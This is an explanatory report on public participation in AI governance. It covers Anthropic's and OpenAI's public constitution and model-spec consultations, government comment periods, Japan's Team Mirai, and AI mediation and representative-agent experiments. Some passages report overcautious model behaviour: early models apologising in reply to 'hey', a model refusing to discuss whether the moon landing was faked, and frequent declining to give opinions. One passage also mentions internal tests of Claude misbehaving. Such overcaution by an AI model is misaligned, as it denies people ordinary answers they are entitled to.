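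*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI alignment, describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it was stricter than that. Participants voted 56% to 25% for the AI to "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" (one of the researchers' 21 starting statements) and 58% to 27% for it to rectify historical injustices, but both principles were excluded because the two groups disagreed. The researchers also left out a pair of conflicting statements, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty. Requiring both groups to agree protects a minority large enough for Polis to recognise as a group, but it also produces a constitution of principles that few people dispute. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, which is where people's values differ most.

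About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

### Comparing the two models

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The first attempts were so anxious to be harmless that they answered "hey" with an apology for earlier responses, and the team had to rebalance the training data. The final scores were close:

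| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. In its 2023 post, Anthropic reported no significant difference in harmlessness, whereas Huang and colleagues call the gap "only just" significant. Their text and table are also inconsistent about whether the row measures harmlessness or harmfulness, so it is unclear which model did better.

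The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers asked the models questions that didn't include enough information to answer, then checked whether they fell back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. In a conversation on SayIt, Tang called it "equally capable, but even more fair" than the model designed by experts. Anthropic described the result as a "clear but small difference" on one benchmark. It trained only one final model on each constitution, so the experiment can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

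On political questions, the public model's answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model's did, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted that, since they had voted for impartiality. The result shows that a model can follow rules chosen by the public without its answers reflecting the public's opinions.

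Nobody directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution, but the researchers did try prompts designed to bring out differences between the two models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific evidence, while the other model refused to answer. In February 2025, *C3AI*, a study of how to write and test such constitutions, still described adherence to individual principles as uninvestigated. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote "We'd call this a success!" in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* and hoped that such processes would be used for the main models.

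### What reached Claude

Weyl and Tang write in *Plurality* that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, "sourced the constitution used to steer model behavior using Polis". Anthropic's account in *The Claude 3 Model Family* doesn't support this. The company says it added one principle from the public process, telling Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those it had published in May 2023.

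One of the 75 public principles reached Claude. It was adopted quickly, about five months after Anthropic published the experiment in October 2023 and in time for Claude's next generation. That is about as long as Taiwan took to get from its 2024 assembly to the anti-fraud law, and longer than the wait Amodei proposes between models.

The public's part in the constitution has since become harder to find. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons, hoping Claude would apply them sensibly in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists five people and "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but its announcement mentions no public vote. The new format may itself make public input harder, because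 Polis produces short, separate statements, which suited a list, and it is less obvious how a thousand people could contribute to a long piece of reasoning.

Anthropic still consults outsiders. In March 2026 it published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, described in its *Societal Impacts*. In May, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported on the company's meetings with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and misbehaviour fell markedly in several internal tests. But Anthropic says only that these discussions "might inform" the constitution, and neither project asked a representative public to decide anything.

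### OpenAI's longer route

OpenAI began funding experiments in democratic input in 2023, through a grant programme that, according to Weyl and Tang, it ran closely with CIP. By the time their book appeared in 2024, OpenAI was forming a "Collective Alignment Team" to build on the results. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader input in future.

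The first changes came with OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published on 27 August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so the 80% partly reflects that training and not only the wording of the Spec.

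Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask the participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant.

These changes came 26 months after the risk exercise with CIP, a period in which OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 2023 survey had taken only two weeks. OpenAI spent most of the 26 months working out what to do with public input and whether to let it change a rule. It has since written that it is still "investing in public feedback mechanisms", which suggests that collective alignment is not yet a routine step in releasing a model.

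### Whether companies have to listen

A company that consults the public usually chooses the question and the timing, and decides alone what to do with the answers, so it may gain legitimacy without giving up any power. Anthropic's policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), says that the method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". The experiment was transparent, since Anthropic listed its judgement calls and published the data. It was less clearly accountable, because participants had no way to object when Anthropic did not use 74 of their principles. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues more broadly that when companies write their own rules for AI, these voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient.

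CIP has a partial answer. It took no money from either company and kept editorial control of the consultations, so neither could alter the findings. Divya Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that CIP started with companies because they were already making the consequential decisions. She defended the imperfect pilots by saying the alternative was to spend ten years designing a perfect process, and she hoped public input would eventually be "encouraged or mandatory". This was a reasonable bet in 2023. Three years later, the companies have repeated the consultations when it suited them, but neither has committed to following the results.

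In the companies' defence, adopting every popular amendment would be careless. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule might allow mass political manipulation, which participants had no reason to think about because they were judging one answer at a time. But unless a company has to explain each decision, outsiders can't tell whether it rejected an amendment for a reason like this or to protect revenue. Taiwan's Join platform imposes a similar duty on ministries. OpenAI partly did this voluntarily in 2025, when it published its data and described proposals it had turned down.

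CIP's newer projects rely less on a single company. Global Dialogues, which it launched in 2024, is a monthly survey of people around the world. A monthly survey would fit easily within the wait Amodei proposes. The pilot put forty questions to 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages, and CIP estimates that it cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as older methods. At least 75% said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to stop any one actor from dominating AI. CIP presents the findings to AI companies and policymakers, but this is a weaker arrangement than it had with OpenAI, which had promised to respond. Another project, Community Models, builds on the Anthropic experiment to let groups shape AI models for their own use. This gives them real control over those models, though not over the ones most people use.

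### Whether governments listen better

Governments can make rules that bind every company, so public input might count for more with them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three occasions on which a government invited comments on AI:

| Country | Comment period | Comments | Government's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Interim response, 17 January 2024 |
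| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Final plan, 12 February 2024 |
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Report to the White House, July 2024 |

Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three for hearing from less than 1% of the population, but that test is unfair because CIP's thousand Americans were a tiny share of the population too. Who responded matters more. Governments heard from people who noticed the invitation and could manage to answer it, and the American request contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. In Colombia, 57.5% of respondents were academics. CIP's samples were more balanced, even with the screening.

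The governments responded no better than the companies. American officials said they had listened but didn't show how the comments had influenced their report. Australia did best, matching public concerns to planned measures and setting up a temporary expert group that advised on safeguards until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. They had only documents and correspondence to judge from, so they may have missed comments that changed an official's mind without this being recorded. But they chose countries that publish the comments they receive, and less open governments may well do worse.

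Of the three consultations, only Colombia's would have fitted within Amodei's waiting period, since two weeks passed between the call for comments and the final plan. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions. They found that the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, and they identified no changes that came from the public.

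## Tests of AI tools meant to speed up deliberation

AI might save time in three parts of public consultation. Staff have to read what people send in, a mediator has to find wording that a divided group can accept, and participants have to give their own time. Language models can now summarise the contributions, draft the wording and even deliberate on people's behalf. Politicians have tried AI summaries in real campaigns, but the evidence on the other two uses comes mostly from online experiments.

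### Summarising thousands of contributions

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without a party. He published his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and also took comments through social media, online forms and an AI phone line. A program called Talk to the City used language models to turn the comments into a map of viewpoints. Weyl and Tang report in *Plurality* that people raised 232 issues and proposed 104 changes in 15 days, and that Anno adopted 85 of the changes.

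Listening and drafting together took about two weeks, well within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes between AI models. But Anno could accept a change without a ministry's consent or a majority, and the manifesto would bind nobody unless he won. He came fifth, with 2.3% of the vote. The count doesn't separate corrections of wording from changes of policy. An AI avatar of Anno answered another 7,400 questions on YouTube. Weyl and Tang call this broad listening, though the avatar mostly told many voters what one candidate thought.

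The city soon took up his methods. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government announced in November 2024 that its digital services foundation had made him an adviser on broad listening, and it asked residents what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. By its own count, it collected 11,388 ideas in three weeks. Nobody had to choose between the ideas, so the exercise tested how many people the city could hear from but not whether their ideas helped it make decisions.

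Anno founded the party Team Mirai in May 2025. According to Asia Times, it won 11 seats in the lower house of parliament in February 2026, with 6.9% of the vote. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), an approving account of the party, reports that its AI app had gathered more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions. After reviewing the suggestions, the party declined to join the major parties in promising a sales tax cut. It is unclear whether it would have taken a different position without the suggestions.

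Anno told HuffPost Korea in August 2026 that citizens' proposals had changed the manifesto during the campaign. He also said the party had used comments on bills, collected through its "Mirai Assembly" website, to question the government in parliament and had sometimes influenced policy. One person can still submit any number of comments on the site, which the party hopes to prevent by checking identities.

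Passing laws is harder because the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has more than two-thirds of the lower house and little reason to make concessions, as Anno acknowledged in Adnkronos' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested*. His party plans to build its record partly through joint bills with other parties, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026). In July 2026, Anno and colleagues from seven parties asked parliament to let members use computers and tablets in the chamber. By 29 October, 97 days later, the LDP had only drafted its own proposal to allow tablets, according to J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026).

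Quick summaries can also lose concerns that few participants raise. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan. If only 200 concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a model may file them under "community impact" or drop them. Weinberg doesn't think governments should go back to reading everything by hand, and he credits AI with letting the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. He proposes showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them correct the summary before officials see it. This would add time, but a few days of checking would fit even within a 60-day wait.

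### Drafting statements a group can accept

In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers tested the Habermas Machine, a mediator built from language models and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
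2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the top drafts.
5. Participants rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

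Deliberating on one question takes about 15 minutes. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than the mediators', and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

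The 2026 paper considers whether this could work for a whole society. It starts from political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that a process can rarely include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully all at once. Tessler and colleagues see the simulated election as a way to build in fairness. Organisers can openly choose the counting rule, including how much it protects a minority. Because the system counts rankings, people also gain less by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But the rankings are a model's predictions, and participants can't see how the model made them. Tessler and colleagues want tools that continuously check whether the mediator follows the chosen principles.

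In their opening example, patients, doctors and other Americans spent 20 years agreeing on a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. The Habermas Machine saves a few minutes each time a group needs a draft, so even hundreds of drafts would save only days out of those 20 years. Larger savings would have to come from running many groups at once, but the 2024 experiment tested only small groups.

People may also agree easily with a statement because it has little content. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines an experiment in which Polis's developers gave Claude the comments from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude summarised the comments, then used its summary to write statements likely to win wide support. One was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' most popular statements were about internet prices, traffic on Scottsville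 Road and conflicts of interest. They voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, but none of Claude's six statements mentioned this.

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, calls such results "illusions of consensus". Her evidence is thin because the developers produced the six statements in 2023 and never tested them with residents. A current model would probably name the road if asked to be specific. But asking for a statement that most people will accept encourages vagueness, however capable the model is. The Habermas Machine partly guards against this by letting participants object that a statement is empty.

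Connor's objection applies to Polis even without a language model. A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial, partly over data protection and partly because its leader saw no connection between the statements Polis presented as consensus. He thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person.

### Deliberating on people's behalf

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents as a way to save participants time. Each pluralistic agent interviews one person and then argues for that person's views in a group. These agents could join far more discussions than anyone has time for. They could also discuss information that a company or government can't make public, which would help with decisions about an unreleased model.

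The researchers began with 1,000 simulated deliberations about rules for swarms of AI agents, with models playing both the citizens and their representatives. The agents always agreed at the earliest point the system allowed, and the simulated citizens were easily satisfied with the resulting text. This fits Connor's suspicion of agreeable wording. The researchers then switched to a task with real trade-offs, in which the group had to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, the priorities included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

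They used this task to study influence in 5,947 more simulated deliberations, randomly varying each agent's instructions. They scored a citizen's influence as 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the budget the citizen wanted and the group's final budget. A citizen who wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and got an even split would score 80.

Citizens had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers also helped, although exaggerating them helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later did better. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on the other four models tested, and those on Mistral had less. Asking an agent for logical arguments instead of personal stories made no significant difference. If real systems behave the same way, people who know how to instruct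 an agent will get more of what they want, and so may people who can pay for a better model.

The researchers then recruited 814 Americans to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each went through three processes in random order, on different AI safety topics:

| Process | How it worked | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
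|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents while another model drafted the policy | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in the debate | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone, also using four mock interviews | 6.1 |

People preferred taking part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between a single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

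The 68% figure matches the results of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. Agents did less well on two other measures of satisfaction. They closed about 58% of the gap when people compared the three processes at the end, and only about 40% in ratings given during the processes.

In "direct discussion", one person talked with four AI agents, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. No participant talked with another human, so the percentages don't measure how close agents come to an ordinary citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly between agents and a discussion with other people.

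Participants in the experiment changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Many seem to have reconsidered during the interview or on seeing the result. These findings give only weak support to the view, which critics of hasty deliberation might hold, that people stop thinking once an agent takes over.

A larger problem is that people liked stubborn agents. Participants with less cooperative agents were more in favour of being represented, compared with speaking for themselves, and one whose agent gave way said it had been "steamrolled". This gives everyone a reason to ask for an agent that won't compromise, and a group of such agents would struggle to deliberate at all. 80% of participants were also at least moderately worried that someone might manipulate the system. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent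 a limited number of turns, but have not tested this. They recommend using agents to extend public input, not to replace it.

### Whether the losing side accepts the decision

Tang's argument that good listening shortens the later stages depends on the losing side accepting the decision, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent. The researchers asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage, and then told each of them that the decision had gone against their vote.

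About half the participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI. Separately, the researchers showed about half of all participants a map of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. Those shown the map listened to the recordings for about six minutes on average. Among people who had not given an interview, seeing the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 of a standard deviation, a large effect. It raised their willingness to comply by about half as much, an effect that fell just short of statistical significance. It did not change which policies people supported.

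The interview made people feel more heard but did little else for the legitimacy of the decision. It also weakened the benefit of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among interviewees. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win consent by collecting more input.

To make the defeats believable, the researchers chose which people the map showed so that the crowd appeared to oppose each participant. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented but was reassured by hearing their own recording. This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it means that people trusted a display designed to misrepresent public opinion. A government could raise trust in the same way without listening to anyone.

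### From satisfaction to binding law

These experiments asked people how they felt about decisions that would never affect them. A law can cost people money for years, and most of the people it binds won't have taken part in the consultation. A company that loses out can hire lawyers or, like Uber in Taiwan, keep fighting for years after a survey has found common ground. We can't tell from high satisfaction scores whether such a company would obey, whether courts would uphold the rule, or whether citizens would still accept it after the first fines. To find out, a government would have to commit to acting on the results of an AI-assisted process, then track compliance and legal challenges.

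Weinberg doubts that most governments are ready for these tools. He argues that the tools already exist, but public bodies lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to control them. Public bodies write vague specifications, which vendors interpret to suit themselves, and often give up the right to inspect the algorithms. No international body certifies software for deliberation, although there are established norms for monitoring election technology. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a summarising tool preserves dissenting views as well as human staff do, and a ban on public use of any tool that fails.

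He supports much of this with invented examples and doesn't survey institutions, so the scale of the problem is uncertain. Taiwan's digital ministry, for example, ran an online assembly and published detailed results. But hiring auditors and agreeing on standards takes far longer than 60 or 90 days. A government that starts only after a dangerous model appears will have to choose between using software nobody has checked and missing the deadline.
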